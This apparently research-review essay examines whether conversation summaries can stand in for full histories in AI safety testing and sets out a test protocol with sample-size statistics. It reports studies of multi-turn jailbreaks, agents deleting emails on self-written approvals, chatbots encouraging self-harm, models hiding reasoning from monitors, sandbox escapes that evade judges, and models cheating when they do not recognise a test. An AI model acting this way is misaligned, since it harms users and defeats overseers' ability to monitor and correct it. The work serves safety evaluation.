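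Even an ordinary summary can make a model look safer. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the compliant answer 45.7% of the time with the full history and the instruction, barely more than the 44.5% without the instruction. When a summary replaced the history, it chose the compliant answer 59.8% of the time, although only about one summary in five still contained the instruction. Those summaries placed the instruction much closer to the question, which would account for roughly 9 points of the 14-point increase.

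Chen's restored summaries also changed how models handled permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague inside the company. Three models completed 99% of these requests with the restored summary and 90% with the full history. Each condition had 84 runs, so the difference is about eight runs. With the full history, the models refused more often than the rule required.

Extra text can also distract a model. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), models scored 15.6 points higher on a personalization test when given only the relevant 1.1% of a user's history than when given the full history. A summary about 5% as long as the full history worked roughly as well as the full history. Similarly, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that one-sentence versions of earlier replies are often enough for a good answer, though neither study measured safety.

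Changing the form of the text while keeping its meaning fixed would give better evidence that form matters. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) does something like this by replacing the text with learned lists of numbers meant to preserve its content. Models of several designs then refused requests less often. But these lists are quite unlike ordinary text, so the result may not apply to written summaries.

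Other changes in behaviour survive compaction. In *ContextEcho*, models that had read a long coding session became more willing to state personal preferences, and compaction didn't reliably reverse this. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the shift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than on what happened in the session. For this behaviour, a test that starts from a compacted session might give much the same result as one with the full history.

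### Summaries that add something false

In the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails without authorization in 13 of 100 sessions after the user's instruction was restated. In one session, it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step. It may look as if the instruction no longer influenced the agent, for reasons that no added fact could fix.

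But a summary can also be wrong about the task. The user had asked the agent to *suggest* emails to delete. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary described the task as *deleting* promotional emails and spam. Restating "don't act until I tell you to" doesn't correct that error, so the agent has to choose between two conflicting accounts of what the user wants. The 100 sessions also came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different prompts, so a few bad summaries could account for many of the failures.

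*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines policies that agents write into their own handover summaries without any basis in the history. According to Woolford and Suzuki, agents can invent permissions as well as restrictions, and have taken unauthorized actions because of false approvals in these summaries.

An addition of this kind might explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke rules more often after compaction than when nobody had stated a rule. But the difference of 22 percentage points could be chance, because with 27 runs in each condition its standard error is about 13 points. Pooled across all seven models, violations were less common after compaction (30%) than without any rule (47%).

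The tester has to delete false statements from a summary as well as restore missing information. If a summary contains the false statement "the user has approved the deletions" and the tester only restores the rule, the false approval may still cause violations, which the tester could mistake for an effect of the long conversation.

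## Multi-turn safety tests and records of real conversations

Multi-turn safety tests and logs of real chats cover behaviour that the compaction experiments leave out, such as giving in to a persistent user or encouraging a delusion. They rarely include the same probe after both the full history and a summary of it, which is the comparison needed to measure a residual history effect.

### History as a changing state

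*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* treats a conversation as a path through hidden states, with each exchange moving the model to a new one. A boundary separates the states in which the model refuses harmful requests from those in which it complies. The hidden state is only a tool for analysis, because the researchers change only the text.

They compared single-prompt attacks with conversations of up to seven turns. A request counted as a failure if a judge model gave any reply the worst of five scores:

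| Model | Best single-prompt method | Multi-turn method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 85.5% |

These gaps reflect more than the effect of history, because the multi-turn method also adapts each message to the previous reply and can retry steps that go badly. A better comparison removes the accumulated history and keeps everything else the same. On a second set of requests, this lowered Llama 3 8B's failure rate by 25.5 points, from 94% to just under 70%. History contributed to the failures, but most of them still occurred without it.

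The researchers also edited the history while keeping the final request fixed. Besides shuffling the earlier scenes, they cut each one to 30% or 50% of its length, and compliance fell. They call this "semantic compression", but it keeps only the start of each scene. A summary would try to keep the main points of the whole scene. The model complied more with only the last scene than with the last two, so more history didn't always increase compliance. Inserting a single refusal reduced compliance wherever it was placed. A summary could easily mention such a refusal, but the study didn't test written summaries.

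For the internal measurements, the researchers used a "refusal direction", a pattern in Llama 3 8B's activations that is associated with refusing. The final-layer value was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. Most of the drop (94%) came at the first turn, when there was almost no history, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a steady drift. The wording and framing of the request also changed at that turn. Harmless technical and creative conversations have low values too, as the paper notes, so a low value doesn't mean that a model is about to comply.

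### Fifty replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful aim. Averaged over three open-weight models and two harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell from 96% for the first reply to 49% for the sixth and about 31% for the fifty-first, so about 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply.

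According to a safety classifier, the simulated user's messages generally became safer as the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the latest message alone doesn't explain the decline. But they acknowledge that a message such as "Go on with the next part" looks harmless by itself and can still ask for something dangerous. They also state that their design doesn't separate the effects of length, user pressure and the model's earlier replies. They could have separated these by resending the last user message after a summary of the conversation, or after the same conversation with the earlier refusals and concessions edited.

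*DailySafe* (2026) keeps the final request fixed. In one pair of conversations, a user is about to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Across 60 such pairs, GPT-6 Sol supported the plan in 17% of runs when the danger was present and 85% when it wasn't. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. The conversation history has a large and desirable effect here, but a summary that includes the vehicle's height should preserve most of it. *DailySafe* also includes single-turn versions of its conversations.

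Conversation history sometimes has little effect on average. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), researchers interviewed models about themselves, in some sessions as if they were therapy clients, and counted recurring themes in the answers. When they removed the earlier answers before each new question, the models still produced 96.4% as much of the measured pattern on average, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. *Please Reach Out* (2026) tested the same description of symptoms after either a neutral message or one suggesting a mental disorder. The effect on how often models recommended professional help also varied from model to model.

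### Hiding the intervention from the judge

In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested ways to stop a chatbot from confirming a user's unsupported beliefs. They wrote nine artificial user personas and ran a 12-turn conversation with each persona under each of three policies: grounding prompts at regular intervals, a safety persona set once, and no intervention. AI judges scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4.

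A judge that sees "Stay grounded in the evidence" in a transcript may score the replies more generously. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the intervention prompts, system messages and reasoning before judging. The replies still contained clues to the policy. A classifier that saw only the masked text identified the policy in 15 of 27 conversations (55.6%), when guessing would get nine right, so they call their study "prompt-masked" rather than fully blinded. Comparisons between summaries and full histories have the same problem if the judge can tell which one the model received.

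Regular grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, *p* = 0.0078). The *p*-value comes from a test suited to small samples. If grounding made no difference, the difference for each of the nine personas would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns of signs. Only four of them, including the observed one, produce an average difference at least this large, and 4/512 is 0.0078. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result for these personas, but the test can't show that they resemble real users.

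The pilot is also far too small to detect rare failures. Even if 27 independent conversations contained no dangerous reply, the true rate could be as high as 10%. The pilot's 27 conversations aren't independent, because each persona appears three times.

The study found no difference between regular grounding and the persona set once (−0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18). If an influence builds up over a conversation, regular correction might work better than a single instruction at the start, but there was no sign of this over 12 turns. The pilot gives each conversation one overall score and has no single-turn or summary condition, so it can't show whether the history caused the unsafe replies.

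### When the agent changes its surroundings

When an agent uses tools, part of the history lies outside the text. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* (2025) describes this with a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state of the world depends on the current state and the agent's action. The paper's hypothesis is that an agent's actions can move the system into a risky state, which can make further risky actions more likely. The researchers found this amplification in an experiment modelled on traffic monitoring.

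For example, an agent that has switched off a traffic camera may later guess at something it would otherwise have checked. If the tester replays the conversation with the camera working, the agent is no longer under pressure to guess, whether it receives the full transcript or a summary. The tester therefore has to restore the original environment, with the camera off, in both cases.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) reduces an agent's history to three facts: the most sensitive data it has accessed (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels) and how far its actions can be undone (three levels). This gives 60 possible states. Much like a sufficient summary, the current state is meant to contain most of the information needed to predict later risk.

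The sixty states in *SafetyDrift* may be too few. In an example from *LatentRiskBench* (2026), an agent collects customer identifiers, accepts a planted instruction to share its work outside the company, and then sends a report. The last step looks ordinary, but whether it is safe depends on who was authorized to receive the report. The three facts in *SafetyDrift* don't include authorization, so a permitted email and a forbidden one could leave the agent in the same state.

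### Logs of delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families reported it. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message.

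To check the AI's coding, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Average agreement was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the AI coder and the human majority, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much lower for some codes. For "the chatbot misrepresents its abilities", the AI's agreement with humans was only 0.08. The AI coder saw only three earlier messages each time, so it could miss a meaning that depended on something further back.

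By this coding, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers checked every message the AI had flagged and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about harming others, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and 33% in another. The counts of 69 and 82 exclude any such messages that the AI failed to flag.

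These percentages don't describe chatbot use in general, because many participants came from a support group, others had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The chatbot claimed sentience or emotions in 18 of the 19 logs, but it is impossible to tell how unusual that is without logs from heavy users who came to no harm.

The most relevant finding for long conversations is that messages expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, went with more than twice as many remaining messages. The analysis predicts the logarithm of the number of messages remaining and controls for the message's relative position in the conversation. If a conversation has *L* messages and a given message is a fraction *p* of the way through, then

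log(messages remaining) = log *L* + log(1 − *p*)

Once *p* is fixed, only the total length *L* can vary. The analysis therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which would also be true if the messages didn't prolong the conversations. Moore and colleagues state that their results are correlations.

Users also react to the chatbot, and this alone can make its behaviour seem to worsen as conversations get longer. In a hypothetical example, the chatbot is agreeable in half of all chats and sceptical in the other half, and its behaviour doesn't change within any chat. After each turn, users leave 2% of the remaining agreeable chats and 10% of the remaining sceptical ones. After 50 turns, 36% of the agreeable chats are still going, compared with 0.5% of the sceptical ones, so agreeable chats make up 99% of those remaining, up from 50% at the start. Someone reading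 the logs would see much more flattery late in conversations, although the chatbot's behaviour never drifted.

One participant had the chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". This suggests that a short text can carry at least some of a long conversation's influence into a new one, but it isn't a clean test because the participant chose and improved the text for that purpose.

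### Replaying the logs to newer models

An experiment can avoid user adaptation by showing different models the same recorded messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from 18 users. At each user message, the tested model received the excerpt up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers scored the reply and then discarded it, so the next test again used the original transcript.

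GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers then added up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpts. As the history grew, GPT-5.4 failed more often to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, with the rate rising from 30.0% to 41.1%.

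These two rates may come from partly different excerpts, because the longest condition includes only excerpts with at least 350 messages before them, while the baseline includes the others too. Excerpts from late in very long conversations may be harder regardless of what comes before them, so the paper's graphs for a uniform sample are a better guide to the effect of context. The researchers also preferred excerpts that made sense without the earlier conversation, which may make the effect look smaller.

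They also estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often the chatbot had already shown the same type of behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effects on flattery and on facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero. This is some of the best evidence that long real conversations affect safety beyond the last few messages. But the extra messages also contain facts about the user, and the experiment did not test whether a summary of those facts would have the same effect. In addition, most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, and a conversation with GPT-5.4 might never have developed the same way.

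GPT-4o itself behaved better in the replay than in the original logs, where 86.2% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour. Moore and colleagues expected this drop as regression to the mean, because they had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. They also note that the replay lacks the original system prompts and any memories from other chats, and may use a different version of GPT-4o. Replaying excerpts chosen without regard to the chatbot's behaviour would remove the first explanation but not the others.

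### What OpenAI has reported

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model might give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but violate its safeguards many messages later. Since the model's weights don't change during a conversation, OpenAI presumably means that the training influences its replies less. OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't compare long chats with summaries of them.

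Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability in a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the people in the delusion logs are far from typical users.

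The choice of cases also affects comparisons between models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. On the mental health test, compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean, because the old model's failures helped determine which cases the test included.

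OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, as it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. A change of tone late in a ChatGPT log may therefore come from a change of model.

By May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains on long conversations. Safe responses improved "by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

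The same update introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a serious risk arises. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Neither score measures omissions, so a note could get full marks on both while leaving out the most important message.

A very small addition to the context can change how a conversation develops. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased over long conversations, but giving the model a running score of that language reduced or reversed the increase. OpenAI also reports safer responses across separate conversations after an update that included summaries of earlier conversations and new training. It doesn't report how ChatGPT responds to the same message when given the full earlier conversations instead of the summaries, so its results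 can't show how much of the earlier conversations' influence the summaries preserve.

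## How to run the test and what its result means for safety testing

Testers can compare full histories with summaries on any model that accepts a long context. Sending the probe is easy, but keeping everything else the same and collecting enough separate conversations takes most of the work.

### The steps in order

The example is again the coding agent that must not deploy code without a review.

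1. Choose one behaviour and one probe. Here the behaviour is deploying without a review, and the probe is a message asking the agent to deploy a named change. The probe should contain every detail the agent needs. Trial runs should produce some violations in at least one condition, because a probe that never produces any can't reveal a difference. Write down the probe, the scoring rule and the main comparison before collecting data.
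2. Generate the histories. The tested model should write its own replies, to real or simulated users with varied projects and manners. Some histories should contain the suspected influence, such as a user who gets the review waived twice, and others of similar length should not.
3. Save the complete state just before the probe: the system prompt, all messages, hidden reasoning, saved notes, tool definitions, model version and settings. For an agent, also take a snapshot of the machine it works on.
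4. Copy that state into the comparison arms, which are the different versions of the context the model will receive. The minimum is an exact replay, an ordinary summary, a restored summary and no history. It is worth adding an arm that repeats the rule at the end of the full history, because a restored summary also moves the rule closer to the probe. Another useful arm keeps the full history but drops the hidden reasoning, which a summary usually loses too.
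5. Write at least five summaries of each history, using the product's own summarizer and instructions. Decide in advance which kinds of facts to restore and how to find false statements to delete.
6. Sample several replies in each arm, sending every probe in a copy that you then throw away. Alternate between the arms, so that a change on the provider's servers affects all of them.
7. Score the replies without telling the judge which arm they came from.

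Lowering the temperature to make the replies more consistent can increase the variance between questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions that a model gets right with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and this variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The test would also no longer measure the model's behaviour at the temperature people use.

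Scoring works best if a program can check whether the deployment happened. If a model has to judge the replies, it should see the probe and the reply but not the history. A phrase such as "As we agreed earlier" can still reveal which arm a reply came from, so the tester should report how often a classifier can identify the arm, as in the prompt-masked pilot.

A judge's mistakes also shrink the measured difference, even if the judge makes them equally often in every arm:

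measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a true difference of 5 points would be measured as 3.9 points. A poor judge therefore makes the difference between the summary and the full history look smaller than it is.

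### What only the developer can do

An outside tester can carry out most of these steps through a commercial API, but with less control:

| Step | Outside tester | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Generate histories | Simulated users, volunteers, public chat collections | Recent conversations with real users, where privacy rules allow |
| Save the state | Own prompts, messages and files; hidden reasoning only in encrypted form, if at all | Also the product's system prompt, memories, inserted messages and routing decisions |
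| Write summaries | Any summarizer the tester runs; can't read an encrypted compaction item | Can read and edit what the deployed system carries forward |
| Sample replies | Usually only the finished text, after any filters | Also unfiltered replies, token probabilities and internal activations |

With open-weight models, anyone can do everything in the last column except obtain the product's data and software. An outsider's result for a commercial model applies to the model accessed through the API, but the same model in a consumer app may have a different system prompt, memory and compaction.

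### Different routes to the same end point

To test for hysteresis, the tester also needs conversations that reach the same end point by different routes. The three routes below each have seven blocks of ten turns. The numbers give the level of user pressure in each block, on the same scale from 0 to 4 as before:

| Route | Pressure in each block | Total | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
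| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Falling | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 15 | 4 |

All three routes have the same length and end at level 2. The tester can end each one with the same ten recorded turns. The files and current instructions must match too. This makes the end points comparable, but using recorded turns hides any effect the route would have had on the model's replies in them.

The three kinds of memory described earlier predict different results. If the model's tendency behaves like a spring, it settles during the final block, and the violation rates are about equal across the routes. If it behaves like an integrator, the steady and falling routes produce the same high rate because their totals match. If it behaves like a latch that switches on at level 4, the rate rises only on the falling route. To get complete curves, the tester can extend the falling route down to 0 and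 send the probe at every level.

The tester should then replace each route with a summary and send the probe again. If the model's behaviour still differs in the same way, a short test can use the summaries, even though the behaviour depends on the route.

### How many conversations

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true violation rates in two arms and *p̄* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

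*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent conversations, with one reply from each:

| Violation rates | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1,059 |

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software for calculations of this kind. The software can also correct for multiple comparisons, which matters here because a test with six arms allows 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance.

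Extra replies from the same conversation can't fully replace extra conversations. Suppose a tester collects 25 replies from each of 40 conversations and finds violations in 10% of the 1,000 replies. If the replies were independent, the standard error would be 0.95 percentage points. But if four conversations produce a violation in every reply and the other 36 never do, the tester effectively has 40 observations, and the standard error is 4.7 points. Miller found a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks, where allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

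Extra replies still help. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in single replies that comes from differences between conversations, and *K* the number of replies per conversation in each arm. Compared with taking one reply, the variance is multiplied by

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*

If *ρ* is 0.3, ten replies reduce the variance to 37%, so about 161 conversations do the work of 435.

The protocol saves more because it sends every history to all the arms. Some conversations probably lead to more violations than others in every arm, and these differences partly cancel when the tester compares arms within each conversation. If *r* is the correlation between a conversation's true violation rates in two arms, the factor becomes

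*ρ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*

With *r* = 0.5, this is 22%, and 96 histories are enough. Even with unlimited replies, the test would need about 65 histories. The values of *ρ* and *r* are invented, and a tester would have to estimate the real ones from a pilot.

Conversations aren't always independent. If 435 conversations come from nine simulated users, the result mainly describes those nine users, so the analysis should treat each user as the unit. Summaries also vary, and ten replies to a single summary reveal little about the summarizer. Two replies to each of five summaries would be better.

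When a test finds no violations, the tester can still calculate the highest violation rate that would fit the result. If the true rate were 12.8%, 27 independent conversations would all be clean 2.5% of the time, so the usual two-sided 95% interval for 0 violations in 27 conversations extends up to 12.8%. (The 10% given earlier for 27 conversations is a one-sided limit.) With 1,000 clean conversations, the upper end is 0.37%.

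### Showing that a summary is good enough

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the summary can replace the history. Suppose 5 of 100 conversations lead to a violation with the full history, and 5 of another 100 with the summary. The observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +5 points. The full history could therefore double the violation rate without this test detecting it.

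To claim that a summary is good enough, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the tester states a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The summary passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive values of that margin. This is equivalent to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.

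If both true rates are 5%, an 80% chance of passing takes this many independent conversations per arm:

| Margin | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 326 |
| ±2 points | 2,034 |
| ±1 point | 8,136 |

With ten replies per arm and the same *ρ* and *r* as before, the tester needs about 450 histories for a margin of ±2 points. A tester who only needs to know that the summary doesn't make the model look too safe can drop one of the two tests, and then needs 1,469 conversations per arm for a 2-point margin instead of 2,034.

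The margin has to suit how serious and how common the behaviour is. Two percentage points may be acceptable for breaking a formatting rule, but if a model encourages self-harm in 0.1% of conversations with the summary, that margin would allow a rate of up to about 2.1% with the full history. Testing for a margin of 0.1 points at that base rate takes about 17,000 conversations per arm.

A weak experiment can also pass an equivalence test. If the probe is so obviously dangerous that the model always refuses, or the judge misses most violations, all the arms will look the same. To guard against this, the tester should include an arm whose summary omits a rule known to affect the model's behaviour. If the experiment can't detect the effect of that omission, its finding of equivalence means little.

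Because opposite effects can cancel in the average, the tester should also report how much the difference varies between conversations.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and some arms may look more like tests than others. For example, a long transcript with typing errors and abandoned tasks looks like ordinary use, while a summary containing "Never deploy without a review", followed immediately by a request to deploy without one, looks like a test. But agents in real products often work from summaries, so a summary in the product's usual format might not seem unusual.

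Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A summary that reduces a six-hour session to one rule could also reveal the test's purpose.

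Mentioning a test may be enough to change how some models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used an unusually obvious trap, so it is weak evidence about tests in general. Still, a 27-point effect from recognising a test would be larger than many of the effects of conversation history that testers are looking for.

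Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to find out whether it suspected a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though not consistently over very long texts. A model that can solve hard maths problems without writing down its steps can presumably also notice that a scenario looks artificial without writing that down.

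AISI's results also show that judges that see only a list of actions can miss successful escapes. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting such a judge, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. Checking the final state of the files and servers is safer than relying on a judge's reading of the log.

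To measure the confound, the tester can show the context from each arm to a separate model and ask whether it comes from a test and, if so, what the test is for. Suppose this detector flags 5% of the full histories and 40% of the summaries. Discarding the flagged cases wouldn't solve the problem, because it would leave different kinds of conversations in the two arms. A better check is to run both arms again with the same added line saying that this is a test and what it measures. If the gap in violations stays the same, a difference in recognition probably doesn't explain it.

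### How laboratories test long interactions

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's current methods into fixed tests of known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing. A fixed test can be as short as one message, but the other methods can all cover long interactions.

Long runs have already exposed failures that OpenAI's existing tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the project's public instructions to submit on GitHub instead. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up, and a test that stopped after half an hour would have missed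 the escape.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and concluded that tests should match the length of real use. It also found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" and that training could improve their recall. OpenAI doesn't report whether a summary containing the instructions would have prevented the failures, so a missing or distant instruction might explain some of them. OpenAI replayed some of the incidents to check its new safeguards, but noted that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

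Anthropic runs automated audits in which one model puts another through invented scenarios that can last many turns. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with access to the model's internals then looked for signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts (cheema, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much treating a situation as a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a good result in a long audit is hard to interpret.

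Bad behaviour in a simulation deserves more weight. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside its assigned task. In the simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

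### Replaying production conversations

Using real conversations is one way to make a test look real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The earlier part of the conversation, called a prefix, stayed fixed. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after each release.

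The replays seem as realistic as the original conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9–100% of cases from ordinary tests. Recorded prefixes are therefore a good source of histories for step 2, although the summaries would need the same check.

The predictions were useful but rough. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

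The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in the product. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the product. With perfect replay software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

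A tester should run the exact replay before any other arm, to check the software. The error factor of 2.5 is encouraging for testers who reuse conversations with an older model, because it includes the effect of having GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations. But an error of that size could still hide a history effect that doubles violations from 5% to 10%.

Recorded prefixes show what real users ask, how they insist and how messy their conversations get, but not how users would react to the new model, because the replay ends after one reply. In early trials, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions, but those predictions were of average rates over all traffic, most of which probably doesn't involve a user pressing a model over many turns until it complies. The ChatGPT data also excluded file attachments, business accounts, API use and coding sessions, and so left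 out many of the longest interactions.

Tools make a replay harder because the files and websites have changed since the original session. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra information, a judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

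OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding new types of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects any failure that appears at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times, and it has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If an audit overlooks subtle failures, they would have to appear more often to be detected.

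People outside the company can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data.

None of these replays included a summary arm. OpenAI could add one by summarizing each long prefix and having the same model reply again from the summary, since it already has the prefixes, replay software and graders.

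### From result to consequence

In the table, "matches" means an arm passes the equivalence test against the full history for one behaviour. If several rows apply, the tester should follow all of them.

| Result | Consequence for safety testing |
|---|---|
| The exact replay doesn't reproduce the original behaviour | Find the missing state before interpreting the other arms |
| No history matches the full history | Single-turn tests suffice |
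| The ordinary summary matches, but no history doesn't | Short tests suffice if they start with a summary of this kind |
| Only the restored summary matches | Better summaries suffice; the tests must include the kinds of facts that were missing |
| The restored summary doesn't match | Full-history tests are necessary; use the arms that repeat the rule or drop the reasoning to look for the cause |
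| Rising and falling routes differ, and their summaries don't reproduce the difference | Full-history tests must include both routes |
| The product compacts conversations | Test the deployed compaction system, over as many rounds as real sessions go through |
| The confidence interval extends beyond the margin | The summary can't yet replace the history; collect more conversations |

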